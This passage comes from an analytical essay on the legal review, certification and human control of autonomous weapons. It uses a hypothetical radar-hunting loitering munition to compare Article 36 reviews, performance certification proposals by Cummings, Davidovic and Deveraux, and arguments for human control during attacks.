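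Article 36 lets each state choose its own review procedure. In its commentary on the protocol, cited in its guide to these reviews, the ICRC infers that states must set up an internal procedure and adds that other parties can ask to be informed about it. Lawyers still debate much else about the duty to review. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines who must conduct the review, what they must review and when, and whether customary law also imposes the duty, which would bind states outside the protocol.

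A reviewer usually begins with specific bans. Rain Liivoja, a law professor who has taken part in the CCW talks, gives anti-personnel mines as an easy case in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, because they are simple devices and the treaty banning them defines them concisely. If no treaty bans the weapon, the reviewer turns to general rules and checks whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects, and whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The radar hunter's warhead is an ordinary explosive and the munition flies to a point source, so a reviewer who treated it like a conventional missile might finish quickly.

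The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The U.S. Department of Defense told SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, in reply to its questions that it has no single, formal review mechanism. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own regulations, some more detailed than others. The legal office that conducts the review also follows its normal procedures, and the lawyer in charge uses professional discretion.

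### Reviewing a weapon that finds its own targets

Reviewers of a rifle can largely leave the choice of target to the soldier, who is already barred by law from shooting at civilians. The radar hunter's software does part of the soldier's job of choosing targets. A reviewer therefore has to assess both what the weapon can actually do and whether it is lawful in itself, which Amoroso calls a new conceptual challenge. In 2023, the CCW group agreed by consensus that reviews of such weapons should consider their technical performance, intended use, possible tasks and types of targets.

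Test results therefore serve as evidence in the legal review. Sanders notes that it is fairly easy to judge whether a bullet hits its target often enough at a given distance. For an autonomous weapon, the reviewer must ask whether the software correctly identifies objects from sensor data, and whether it can abort a strike if other objects appear within the blast radius. Somebody must also decide how well the weapon has to perform to be lawful, which Sanders calls a policy decision that states have hardly explored.

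The legal significance of the munition's error rate depends on where it is used. Suppose it mistakes a civilian radar for a military one in 2% of encounters. In an empty valley, there are no civilian radars to mistake. Near a port with forty ships' radars, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 55%, if the errors are independent. A lawyer could reasonably approve the munition for use in the valley but reject it for use near the port.

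Trabucco warns that unrepresentative training data can lead to systematic misidentification, and so to attacks that violate the principle of distinction. In 2023, the State of Palestine gave the CCW group the example of software that might associate all men of military age with combatants. A test set with the same bias would not reveal the fault, so the reviewer needs to know how engineers collected both the training data and the test data.

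If the legal case for a weapon relies on its crew, the reviewer also needs evidence about the crew. Trabucco points out that an operator may respond differently to a display that gives a 95% probability that a target is an enemy than to one that emphasises the 5% probability that it is not. A reviewer who counts the operator as a safeguard should therefore ask for trials in which real crews use the final display after completing their normal training. An essay for the Hoover Institution recommends Human Readiness Levels, a method for checking that users are prepared before a system moves to its next stage of development.

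All this goes well beyond weapons lawyers' usual work. *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), by Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski for the Lieber Institute, lists difficulties that officials and experts identified at a 2023 meeting in Sydney. One was how to separate the review of a weapon from the legal advice that commanders receive during operations, because the weapon or its surroundings may change after deployment. Damian Copeland, the Australian colonel who chaired the next meeting, proposes a functional approach. For the radar hunter, that would mean examining the searching, matching and diving functions separately, since a fault in the matching software has different legal consequences from a fault in the autopilot.

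### How a reviewer's conditions shape control

Because Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances", a reviewer can find that a weapon is lawful only within certain limits. These limits can determine which controls the engineers build. The table gives four conditions that a reviewer might attach to the radar hunter.

| Condition | Evidence behind it | How to enforce it | What the crew still decides |
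|---|---|---|---|
| No use in towns | Testers flew it only over open country | Orders, or a stored map that blocks launch | The search area, and whether the map is up to date |
| No more than 40 minutes of searching | Measured drift when satellite navigation is jammed | A timer that needs no radio signal | Whether to set a shorter time |
| A working abort link | Trials in which crews stopped attacks in time | The munition breaks off if it loses the link | Whether to abort |
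| Military signatures only | Comparison with civilian radars | A locked signature library | Which signatures to load |

The time limit could come directly from a test result. If the munition drifts by up to 100 metres a minute without satellite navigation, and the nearest village is five kilometres outside the search area, it could reach the village after fifty minutes. A forty-minute limit leaves a margin of one kilometre. If engineers later fit a better navigation unit, they can ask the reviewer for a longer limit, and the reviewer will know what evidence to look for.

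Conditions built into the hardware are more reliable than ones that depend on orders. A commander under attack may be tempted to ignore the manual and send the munition into a town, but cannot override a built-in timer. Orders are more flexible, though, and some conditions need judgement that no timer or map can supply. Sanders wants states to specify how people at later stages will enforce limits set earlier, and expects rules of engagement for autonomous weapons to need more detail than those for other weapons.

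A legal reviewer's conditions can greatly affect a weapon's military value. If the reviewer requires the munition to break off whenever it loses its abort link, the air force will not get the resistance to jamming that it asked for. The reviewer could instead require the link only where civilians might appear, and let the munition continue without it over an area that the commander has checked and found empty. This condition seems better because it requires the link where an abort command is most likely to save someone.

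The risk that remains after all the steps is hard to add up. For example, if a munition picks the wrong emitter in four of every hundred launches, jamming cuts the link in half of all flights, and crews with a working link catch half of the errors, then crews will stop one of the four wrong attacks and three will go ahead. Each group's decision would look reasonable on its own. Testers might have accepted the four errors because crews could abort, while the designers of the crews' training assumed that the testers had made errors rare.

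Sanders recognises this danger. She writes that the approach will work only if people set rigorous standards at each stage and understand how each risk they accept adds to the total. She also fears that officials will assume legal compliance is someone else's problem, and worries that Australia's system mostly describes what a modern military already does when it buys and uses weapons. This makes the system easy to adopt, but a military could do so without changing anything. When she wrote in 2024, Australia had not yet filled in the specific legal standards.

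### Weapons that learn or change after approval

A reviewer can only assess the weapon as tested, and Lundgren and Wood warn that software that keeps learning in combat may soon behave differently. A commenter on the ICRC blog post *Autonomous control is human control* (2018) raised the same problem, and could not see how programmers would still have control once a machine had learned something they could not anticipate. The reply was that developers would have to restrict what the weapon could learn, so that anything it learned would be consistent with the law.

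This could work for some functions. The radar hunter might learn to fly a more efficient search pattern while its area, flight time and signature library stay locked. The reviewer would then approve those limits and would not need to predict each pattern. Letting the munition learn what counts as a target is much more dangerous, because that is what the reviewer approved. An enemy could also try to train the munition to classify a civilian radar as military.

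Updates written by engineers are a more common problem, and wartime makes it worse. In April 2026, the ICRC brought legal advisers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv to discuss how to review weapons that many groups develop and modify. According to HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), they considered how reviews could remain effective for systems that change continuously. For example, if programmers update a drone every two weeks and a full review takes two months, four more versions will be ready by the time the lawyers finish.

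States have not agreed on which changes require renewed review, and Sanders and Cavdarski list the question among those the Sydney experts left open. The Pentagon's test is whether a "substantial" change takes the weapon outside its earlier approval. Trabucco makes commanders responsible for arranging legal reviews of substantially altered systems, where necessary, and gives operators a role in authorising updates. It seems unwise to leave either job to a unit at the front, which may have no weapons lawyer and strong reasons to want the update.

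A better test might be whether the change undermines the evidence behind one of the reviewer's conditions. For the radar hunter, a patch that extends battery life would need no new review as long as the forty-minute timer still works. A new display would need one, since the crew trials used the old display. So would a new target signature that resembles a civilian radar. The munition could need a new review even if nobody has changed it, for example if a ferry company installed surplus military radars on its ships. Lawyers could agree beforehand on which kinds of update engineers may release after standard tests, and concentrate on the rest.

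### How many states review their weapons

This position depends on states holding reviews, and there is evidence of this for only a few. The ICRC knew of nine states with a review procedure in 2006. According to a 2016 briefing from the campaign group Article 36, six states had briefly outlined their procedures in the CCW talks. SIPRI (2017) described the procedures of nine countries and wrote that only "a very limited number" were known to have a formal mechanism. Liivoja judged in 2024 that a handful of states appear to carry out reviews and that fewer still have published any.

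No authoritative current count seems to exist. According to these accounts, at least thirteen states have some established practice or formal procedure: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. Twelve of them are parties to the protocol, about 7% of its 174 members. The real number may well be higher, because states can review weapons without announcing it. However, a state with a procedure may never have used it on an autonomous weapon.

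Secrecy makes it hard to know how good the reviews are. If the air force's lawyers attached a forty-minute limit to the radar hunter, foreign governments and the public would probably never learn of it, or of a later decision to remove it. In another essay for the Hoover Institution, Trabucco contrasts autonomous weapons with chemical ones, whose stockpiles international inspectors could count and destroy. Algorithms leave few physical traces, so an outsider would struggle to check a state's claims even with access to the weapon.

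Each state also reviews its own weapons under its own interpretation of the law, and Liivoja acknowledges that differences in interpretation affect the results. A reviewer who thinks, as Sari believes the ICRC does, that an operator must fully verify the target before launch would have to reject a munition that searches an area for unknown radars. A reviewer in another country who accepts verification by the munition's sensors could approve it. Both would have reviewed the weapon honestly, and current law makes nobody responsible for settling the disagreement.

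Defenders reply that a new treaty would need legal reviews just as much. If states banned unpredictable autonomous weapons, for instance, someone would have to determine whether a particular weapon was unpredictable. Liivoja therefore regards the choice between new rules and better reviews as a false choice, and expects any new rules to have negligible effect without effective national reviews. This is a convincing reason to hold reviews whatever the law turns out to be, but it does not show that existing law is sufficient. In the early CCW talks, the states that spoke most about legal reviews firmly opposed binding rules, so critics had some reason to suspect that reviews were a way to avoid such rules.

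Another reply is that practice is improving. Estonia and Finland have formalised their procedures, France has issued instructions for its reviewers, and several other states have updated their guidelines. Australia has convened three expert meetings, in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in 2025, where officials compared their methods. The first produced a list of thirty possible good practices. At the third, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), government experts explained how they review autonomous weapons in particular. Governments can share such methods without disclosing secrets about any one weapon.

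These meetings may have improved reviews mainly in countries that already took them seriously. The abstract of the report on the 2024 meeting, reproduced in *Weapons* (barnoldlaw, 2024), refers to a community of "like-minded" states and lists experts from eight states, which did not include China, Israel, Russia or Türkiye. It also describes the practice of legal review as "far from universal". The campaign group Article 36 suggests going further than exchanging methods, for example by publishing certain results and reopening a review when new evidence of harm appears.

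Reviewers may also face harder cases in future. The ICRC (2026) reports that forces already use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. A lawyer can approve such use with few assumptions about the software. But the ICRC also says forces are loosening the limits on where they use these weapons and what they target. With looser limits, reviewers will have to rely more on test data and on the crew, the areas where legal standards are least developed.

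### Command instead of control

Some researchers, several of them Australian, accept that people should make decisions throughout a weapon's life but think "control" is the wrong name for this role. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and propose "meaningful human command" instead. In Australian military doctrine, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and makes decisions and leads. Control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinates do to carry out orders.

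Hepworth and colleagues take as their model mission command, which grew out of Prussian practice and is now NATO's overarching command philosophy. A commander explains an operation's purpose, the result it should achieve and the acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to work out how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues consider which principles of mission command a machine could satisfy, and conclude that for several the answer depends on the machine's role and abilities.

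*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) examines when a person can make a responsible decision. It cites the requirement that whoever verifies targets and starts an attack should have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and should be accountable for the outcome. The radar hunter's operator has eight seconds between the alert and the last moment to abort, which leaves no time to deliberate. Devitt proposes that people draw up an "advance control directive" before deployment, when they do have time.

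Adopting command as the standard would change what engineers work on. They give an operator control over the radar-hunting munition by improving the display, the alert and the abort link. Supporting command would require a way for the commander to specify which battery matters, why, by when, and what the munition must avoid. The munition would have to turn this order into a search, detect when the order no longer fits the situation, and record what it did. It would depend less on a radio link, which suits a force that expects jamming or wants one person to direct fifty drones.

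For simple weapons, the change would mostly be in wording. If a munition accepts only an area, a time and a list of signatures, a commander can express intent to it only in those terms, and Trabucco already counts such limits as human control. Hepworth and colleagues' criticism applies most strongly to the narrower idea that an operator must approve or watch every attack.

With more capable weapons, the demands of command and legal review could conflict. Testers can check a timer in an afternoon, but they would need far more trials to learn how a weapon acts on a commander's intent in unfamiliar situations. Mission command also values initiative, while the CCW draft text would prohibit a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention. If a munition followed an enemy battery into the next valley, it would serve the commander's intent but break the limit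 on which its legal approval depended.

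## Certified performance in place of operator control

Some specialists would make tests the main safeguard for autonomous weapons, although a weapon that acts on a commander's intent is hard to test. They think officials should judge a weapon by how well it performs before release, because a person who approves or watches each attack is often unnecessary and sometimes makes the result worse. Under their proposal, an authorised body would certify the weapon, either on its own or together with its crew.

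### Cummings's argument

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics, called for "meaningful human certification" in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In her view, the rival phrase, "meaningful human control", has no settled meaning. It could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches it until impact and can call it off. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* likewise reports that early campaigners used the phrase in shifting senses, and that one of them later said it meant processes and rules, not physical control.

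Cummings also argues that people decide badly in the last moments before an attack. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. People controlled every step, and one government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

Her next premise is that people make the most important decisions before the mission. In May 1999, the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners using faulty maps had supplied the wrong coordinates for a Yugoslav warehouse. On such missions, a team chooses the target days or weeks ahead and a senior official approves it after consulting lawyers. The pilot is busy flying and watching for enemy missiles, and can add little to that decision. Cummings concludes that people exercise the most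 meaningful control when they decide beforehand what to attack and under what conditions.

Finally, she argues that machines already do some of these jobs better. The Tomahawk cruise missile can hit a building over 1,000 miles away with an accuracy of metres, which she considers much better than a pilot could manage. She thinks militaries would be obliged to use a weapon that also proved "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances" against moving and unexpected targets.

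Cummings therefore wants certification at two levels. Senior people would certify that a target is legitimate, and rigorous tests would show that the weapon can identify and engage it more reliably than a human could. Manufacturers and the armed services would carry the burden of proof, and manufacturers would lose the indemnity that protects them in the United States when their weapons cause battlefield accidents.

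Her examples only partly support this. People select the Tomahawk's targets, so it provides little evidence about weapons that find their own. Cummings wrote in 2019 that human control was still critical for those weapons, because computer vision was too unreliable and engineers did not know how to certify it. She would let certification replace the operator only once a weapon had passed, and she did not expect weapons that rely on machine learning to pass soon.

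The two accidents also count partly against her argument. In the embassy bombing, the advance human approval she wants to rely on failed. In 1994, one air controller had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the fighters did not know this. A machine in the fighter pilots' place might also have lacked that information.

Cummings (2026) repeats her call in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, arguing that weapons move too fast for people to oversee them directly, so testing must improve dramatically. She takes a harder line on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, she calls for a moratorium on its use in weapons until developers can predict when it will produce false output. Much of her evidence concerns GPT-4, which newer models have far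 surpassed, including in mathematics. But her demand doesn't depend on average scores, because a certifier needs to know when a system will fail, and a model that fails less often may still fail unpredictably.

### Operators who learn to agree

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic reaches a similar position with a different argument in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022). Davidovic argues that whether a weapon works better with a person approving its targets is a question of fact, and that if it works better without one, safety is no reason to add a person. Davidovic also sees no significant moral difference between choosing one target and describing the targets inside a box drawn on a map, provided the information is equally good.

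Davidovic also doubts that tested operators exercise much control. In a hypothetical case, software marks legitimate targets, but testers wrongly distrust it whenever something resembling a school bus is nearby. When the designers remove the misleading image from the display, the testers agree with the software more often and accuracy rises. A person still approves every target, but engineers have adjusted the display to make that person more likely to approve.

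A body that certifies a weapon together with its crew could reward crews for agreeing with the machine. It could guard against this by planting machine errors in the trials and counting how many the crews catch. A crew that catches none adds no protection against those errors, however well the crew and weapon score together.

### Deveraux and the missing rules for use

Cummings thinks control in the final moments is largely an illusion. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army major's monograph for the Army War College, starts from the claim that people always control autonomous weapons, because they design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. Deveraux thinks the debate has focused too narrowly on what an operator can do after activation.

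Deveraux would redefine the "loop" of human involvement to cover every decision about a weapon's design and use. This is a fair description of where many decisions are made, but it is useless as a test of human control because every weapon would pass, even a munition sent to search half a country for a month. The monograph is more valuable on what people should have to do before they launch a weapon.

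Deveraux finds that Directive 3000.09 covers how to develop, test and approve an autonomous weapon and requires training, but gives commanders little guidance on using one. They must use it with "appropriate care" and follow the law, as with any weapon. The word "appropriate" occurs nearly two dozen times. For an approved radar-hunting weapon, for example, the directive does not specify which rank may order a launch or what the staff must check first.

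The proposed remedy has four parts:

- **Certification** would apply to people. An Army centre would take charge of doctrine and training, and those who plan or operate the weapons would earn a formal qualification through coursework and simulated missions.
- **Authority** to launch would vary with the weapon and the theatre. A division might control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, and a brigade or battalion the less controversial ones.
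- **Restrictions** would come mainly from a planning checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, types of target and the longest time a weapon may operate without human contact.
- **Accountability** would require units to investigate unintended engagements and share what they learn, possibly through a database like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation mishaps.

Deveraux would treat the requirement for appropriate human judgement as met if a certified staff had planned a lawful attack in this way. In one of the monograph's scenarios, loitering munitions monitor an enemy supply road and may attack any group of three or more vehicles, or anything they identify as a bulk fuel carrier. Three lorries could be an aid convoy, and a fuel tanker could be on its way to a hospital. To set safe limits, the planners would need to know who else uses the road, which a course on the weapon cannot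 teach them.

Cummings's proposal would set a performance standard for the weapon itself. Deveraux's sets no such standard but would provide qualified people to use the weapon. Deveraux thinks the military is unlikely to field a weapon that identifies targets poorly.

### What a certificate would have to state

No agreed certificate for autonomous weapons seems to exist, so the radar hunter serves as an illustration here. Its certificate would first define a task, such as finding and attacking two types of air-defence radar in open country for up to forty minutes with satellite navigation jammed. Boyd, Conn and Trabucco (2025) explain in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry* that AI becomes less reliable as conditions depart from its training data, so the task has to be narrow. They also warn that narrow limits and close human control can make a system more of a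 hindrance than a help. A sound certificate might therefore cover too few situations for an air force to want the weapon.

The obvious benchmark for a performance threshold is a trained person doing the same task, since that is often the real alternative. Cummings wants the machine to be significantly better than that person. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. It would accept a lower standard, under which the weapon recognizes enemy uniforms about as well as a human combatant in a similar situation.

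Either standard can mislead if testers reduce performance to one number. Suppose a crew and the munition each encounter 80 military and 20 civilian radars, and the crew holds fire when in doubt:

| | Military radars attacked | Civilian radars attacked | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | 60 | 1 | 79 |
| Munition | 78 | 2 | 96 |

The munition is far more accurate overall, but it attacks twice as many civilian radars. A certificate should therefore set a separate limit on unintended engagements, though testers need more trials to confirm that a weapon meets a lower limit.

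The choice of human operators for the comparison matters just as much. A developer could make the munition look better by testing it against tired operators with small screens and eight seconds to decide. A fairer trial would give operators the time, training and equipment that the air force could realistically provide, and would also test the crew and munition working together. Even then, average error rates may not show how errors spread. A decoy that fools one copy of the munition may fool every copy with the same software, whereas human crews tend to make different mistakes from one another.

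The certificate would also name the crew's qualification, the display they trained on and the software version. If programmers changed the targeting software or the display, the certificate would lapse until testers had repeated the affected trials. Davidovic and Regan (2023), in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, likewise want testing to run from "cradle to grave".

Certification can be combined with operator control. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that the US Congress require both certification when the government buys AI systems and at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. The radar hunter's crew has eight seconds, which would already meet that minimum.

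### How far the comparison with aviation holds

Aviation authorities certify an airliner's design and license its pilots, then let the pilots carry passengers without an inspector on board. The authorities rely on much more than tests before release, so their example may not support approving weapons on such tests alone.

Airline fleets fly millions of hours a year, so even rare faults are discovered. An American airline captain normally needs at least 1,500 flight hours. The radar hunter, by contrast, flies for two hours at most, destroys itself if it succeeds, and may have no combat record when a war begins. The Patriot air-defence system has an unusually long record for a weapon, but its manufacturer counts only a little over 250 combat engagements in more than thirty years, according to Deveraux.

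After an airliner crashes, investigators usually recover its recorders and publish what they find. Cummings thinks sharing accident reports was key to solving commercial aviation's problems with new automation in the 1990s. But a munition's memory is likely to be destroyed in the strike, often behind enemy lines, and Deveraux accepts that many strikes would go unobserved, so a mishap database would miss some of the worst errors.

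Those missing reports matter because designers do not foresee every kind of failure. In Cummings's analysis of self-driving car crashes in California in 2023, half involved possible false detections, in which cars braked for obstacles that were not there, and a third involved unexpected actions by other road users. Developers had not anticipated either problem and discovered both only after the cars were on the road. Cummings wants physical test ranges so that militaries can find such faults before a war.

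An airliner also works in a fairly stable environment, where dangers such as storms do not adapt to its sensors. An enemy would study the radar hunter's sensors and change its behaviour to deceive them, and a new decoy could make the weapon's certificate out of date.

Pilot licensing also assumes that examiners know roughly how people learn, which lets them judge a candidate from a short test. Someone who lands well at several airports can probably land at another, but examiners cannot assume the same of software. Technology and Society shows a program that labels vehicles correctly in normal positions but mislabels them in unusual ones, such as when a school bus is on its side. Image recognition has improved since 2019, but an examiner can still infer less about new situations from a program's good score than from the same score by a person.

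Certification can fail even with aviation's advantages. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. They could ground it because the crashes were public knowledge. Aviation also does not show that certification can replace an operator, since certified airliners still carry pilots.

### A certificate and a single attack

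Critics can accept a certificate's figures and still object that the figures describe a class of situations, while the law requires a judgement about a particular attack. Their legal premise appears in *Bombs, Bots*, which uses it to defend autonomous weapons. Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, on protecting civilians and taking precautions, mainly regulate attacks, not weapons. The radar hunter could therefore be lawful to use in the empty valley but unlawful to use near the port, with the same certificate in both places.

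Some critics want a firmer rule. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) argues for prohibiting weapons that no person supervises, but accepts that some supervised weapons may be permissible under strict conditions.

Defenders of certification reply that a commander still judges each use. In a 2021 paper for the think tank CNAS, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, describes an engagement as a sequence of actions ending in an attack. He considers the standard of appropriate judgement met if the sequence follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* likewise makes the person who deploys the weapon responsible for asking whether it is predictable enough for the particular mission.

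The article's example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone that recognises uniforms would probably kill three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. The article argues that if the target is important enough to justify the bomb, the law requires the commander to choose the drone. To make this choice, the commander needs test results to estimate the drone's errors. But the commander must also know how many civilians are inside and what else stands nearby, and a certificate cannot include that information.

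The reply works well here because the commander knows the building, but it is weaker for the radar-hunting munition, whose commander knows only the search area. What the commander knows at launch will probably stay true for forty minutes over a small valley, but it may not for a day over a large region. Better recognition of radars would not help the munition detect that a family had moved in next door. Cummings suggests that a future weapon might detect a child in the last seconds and divert itself, but it would also need sensors and tests for that task.

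The Pentagon faced this difficulty with the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a weapon designed to search an area for ground targets. It performed successfully in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, whom Deveraux quotes, leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially for larger search areas or longer missions.

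## Required human control during use

Supporters of binding rules on use share the Pentagon's worry about large search areas and long missions, but conclude more broadly that even careful approval before fielding cannot replace human control over a particular attack. They argue that the officials who approve a weapon cannot know the facts that will make an attack lawful or unlawful. The ICRC, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and a group of states seeking a treaty take this position, though they differ on how much control an attack needs.

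### Facts that exist only at the time of attack

Officials approve a type of weapon for a type of situation, but the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to each attack. Suppose a crew launches the radar-hunting munition into a valley at 2.00 pm to clear the way for aircraft due at 3.00 pm. The latest drone pictures show no civilians near any radar site. At 2.20, headquarters cancels the flight. At 2.30, a bus breaks down beside one of the radars, and five minutes later the munition detects that radar and dives at it.

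The munition has performed as well as it did in its tests, correctly recognising a military radar inside the approved area and within its forty-minute limit. But the proportionality judgement has changed since the launch, because the passengers are now in danger and destroying the radar brings much less advantage. If the radar's crew had surrendered to advancing troops at 2.25, the munition would have hit prisoners and their captors, so the attack would have failed the requirement of distinction too.

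The duty to take precautions also continues after launch. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Without an abort link, a headquarters that learned of the bus could not stop the attack. If the air force could avoid this duty by arguing that its crew couldn't see the bus, forces would have an incentive to buy weapons that keep crews from seeing what they are attacking.

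According to the campaign group Article 36 (2024), the key feature of autonomous weapons is that sensor processing determines exactly what is struck, when and where, after people have made their decision. Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and picking out the actual person or object ("individuation"). For the radar hunter, people can do much of this in advance. Intelligence staff study the valley, testers measure the receiver's error rate, and lawyers decide that two types of radar are military objectives. But nobody can pick out the actual radar until the munition has found it.

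This shows that verification is unfinished at launch, but not that a person has to finish it. Defenders of certification could say that a commander fulfils the duty to verify by sending a munition with a reliable receiver. The usual answer is that the law binds people, not machines, and that recognising a signal is very different from judging whether destroying a radar justifies the danger to a bus. This answer is stronger on proportionality than on distinction, because a radar-hunting munition can recognise a military signature but cannot detect buses or receive word that headquarters has cancelled the flight.

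Campaigners also argue that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, as the Stop Killer Robots coalition insisted in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the CCW talks in March. After the strike beside the bus, the crew could say that they had followed the manual, the testers that the munition had performed as measured, and the officials that they had approved it only for areas without civilians, and all three claims might be true.

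The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and limits the others to targets that are military objectives by nature. In its 2021 position, it also wanted people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene. Under these rules, the radar hunter's designers would have to leave out any mode for attacking people, keep civilian types of radar out of its library, and give people a way to stop an attack.

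### The comparison with missiles and mines

Ordinary weapons also act after the last human decision. A cruise missile may fly for an hour while nobody can see what has happened at its destination, and a mine may lie in place for years before it explodes. Opponents of new rules can reasonably ask why a munition that searches for a target for forty minutes needs special treatment.

Supporters reply that a decision made at launch is less reliable when the delay is long, the area is large or the description of the target is broad. To illustrate the effect of delay, suppose civilians arrive near a radar at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that somebody has arrived since launch is under 1% after a one-minute missile flight, about 28% after forty minutes and about 99% after nine hours. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, can loiter for nine hours.

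The larger the area in which a weapon can attack, the more its crew needs to know. A crew that fires a missile at one radar has to know the surroundings of one site. If the missile can attack radars anywhere in a valley with a dozen possible sites, the crew has to know the surroundings of all twelve, and the enemy can still move a radar somewhere else.

The more broadly people describe the target, the more of the choice they leave to the weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, on the last day of the CCW talks in September the chair made much the same distinction as the Pentagon does between a particular formation of tanks and a model of tank. If people specify only a class of targets and the system selects which objects in that class to attack, it still counts as an autonomous weapon.

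Mines are a poor precedent for leaving autonomous weapons unregulated. An anti-vehicle mine stays in one place, but it can remain there for years and may explode under any vehicle heavy enough. Many states found it unacceptable that anti-personnel mines could similarly be set off by anyone, and banned them by treaty. A CCW protocol also restricts mines.

All three differences are matters of degree, so supporters have to concede that a decision at launch is sometimes enough. A radar-hunting weapon confined to two square kilometres of empty desert for five minutes raises few problems that a missile does not. The argument from facts therefore shows that the decision must be made by someone who knows the particular attack, and no official who approves a weapon before deployment has that knowledge. Whether someone must also watch the weapon after launch depends on how quickly the facts could change.

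### Amoroso and Tamburrini's graded model

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini propose a scheme in which the required human control varies with the weapon and its use. They want people to catch the weapon's errors, answer for violations, and decide whether to take a life. They argue that no single rule suits every weapon. Control only at the planning stage would be too little for a munition that loiters over a town, and a ban on all autonomy would rule out missile defences that few people object to.

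Their five levels of control adapt a list by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What happens | When the model allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | As an agreed exception, such as for targets that people chose during planning |
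| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a supervisor can abort | As an agreed exception, only for defence against objects |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human part | Not allowed, unless time and space are so limited that the choice of target is traceable to a person |

States would write the exceptions as if-then rules. The "if" part would cover what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a well-structured environment, then it is enough for a human to supervise it with the power to abort. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making are all reasons to require more human control.

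Their argument about responsibility uses the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur without that order. To claim such control, the commander must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one in the plan. The commander can be less confident of this if the enemy can move a radar from an empty hillside to hospital grounds while the munition is in the air.

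The radar hunter attacks and loiters, so it would fall under the default. Its designers would need to give it a radio link, a mode in which it waits, and a display that shows the crew several emitters to choose from. If jamming cut the link, it could not attack. Designers would also have to make clear to the crew why the software presents those emitters, and instructors would have to teach the software's known and likely failures. A munition that picked one emitter for the crew to approve or reject would be at level 3 and need an agreed exception, even though the Pentagon would class it as semi-autonomous and exempt it from senior review.

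A British case shows that rules of use can force changes to a weapon's design. The only way to use an early version of the Brimstone, an air-launched missile, was for the operator to mark an area in which it would find its own targets. The rules of engagement for Afghanistan did not allow this, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify its missiles to let people select targets by laser. If a reviewer had asked earlier where the missile would be used, the air force might not have needed to modify it.

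The model's weak point is its procedure for exceptions. Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree on each exception internationally, with everything else staying at the two highest levels of control. If states decided by consensus, as they do in the CCW, one government could block an exception for Phalanx and leave ships' crews selecting each incoming missile by hand. The default protects civilians from careless exceptions, but navies are unlikely to accept it unless states write the obvious exceptions into the treaty from the start.

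### The freedom not to shoot

A weapon might eventually be capable enough to notice the bus and break off its attack, and the argument from facts would then no longer apply. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) raise an objection in *Programmed to Obey* that would still apply, because they assume that autonomous weapons can follow the law as well as soldiers do, or better.

They start from the premise that the laws of war permit attacks on legitimate targets but never require them, so a soldier may decline to fire at somebody the law allows them to kill. Their example comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who quotes George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw a half-dressed enemy soldier running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. He didn't shoot, partly because he was a poor shot and partly because a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature.

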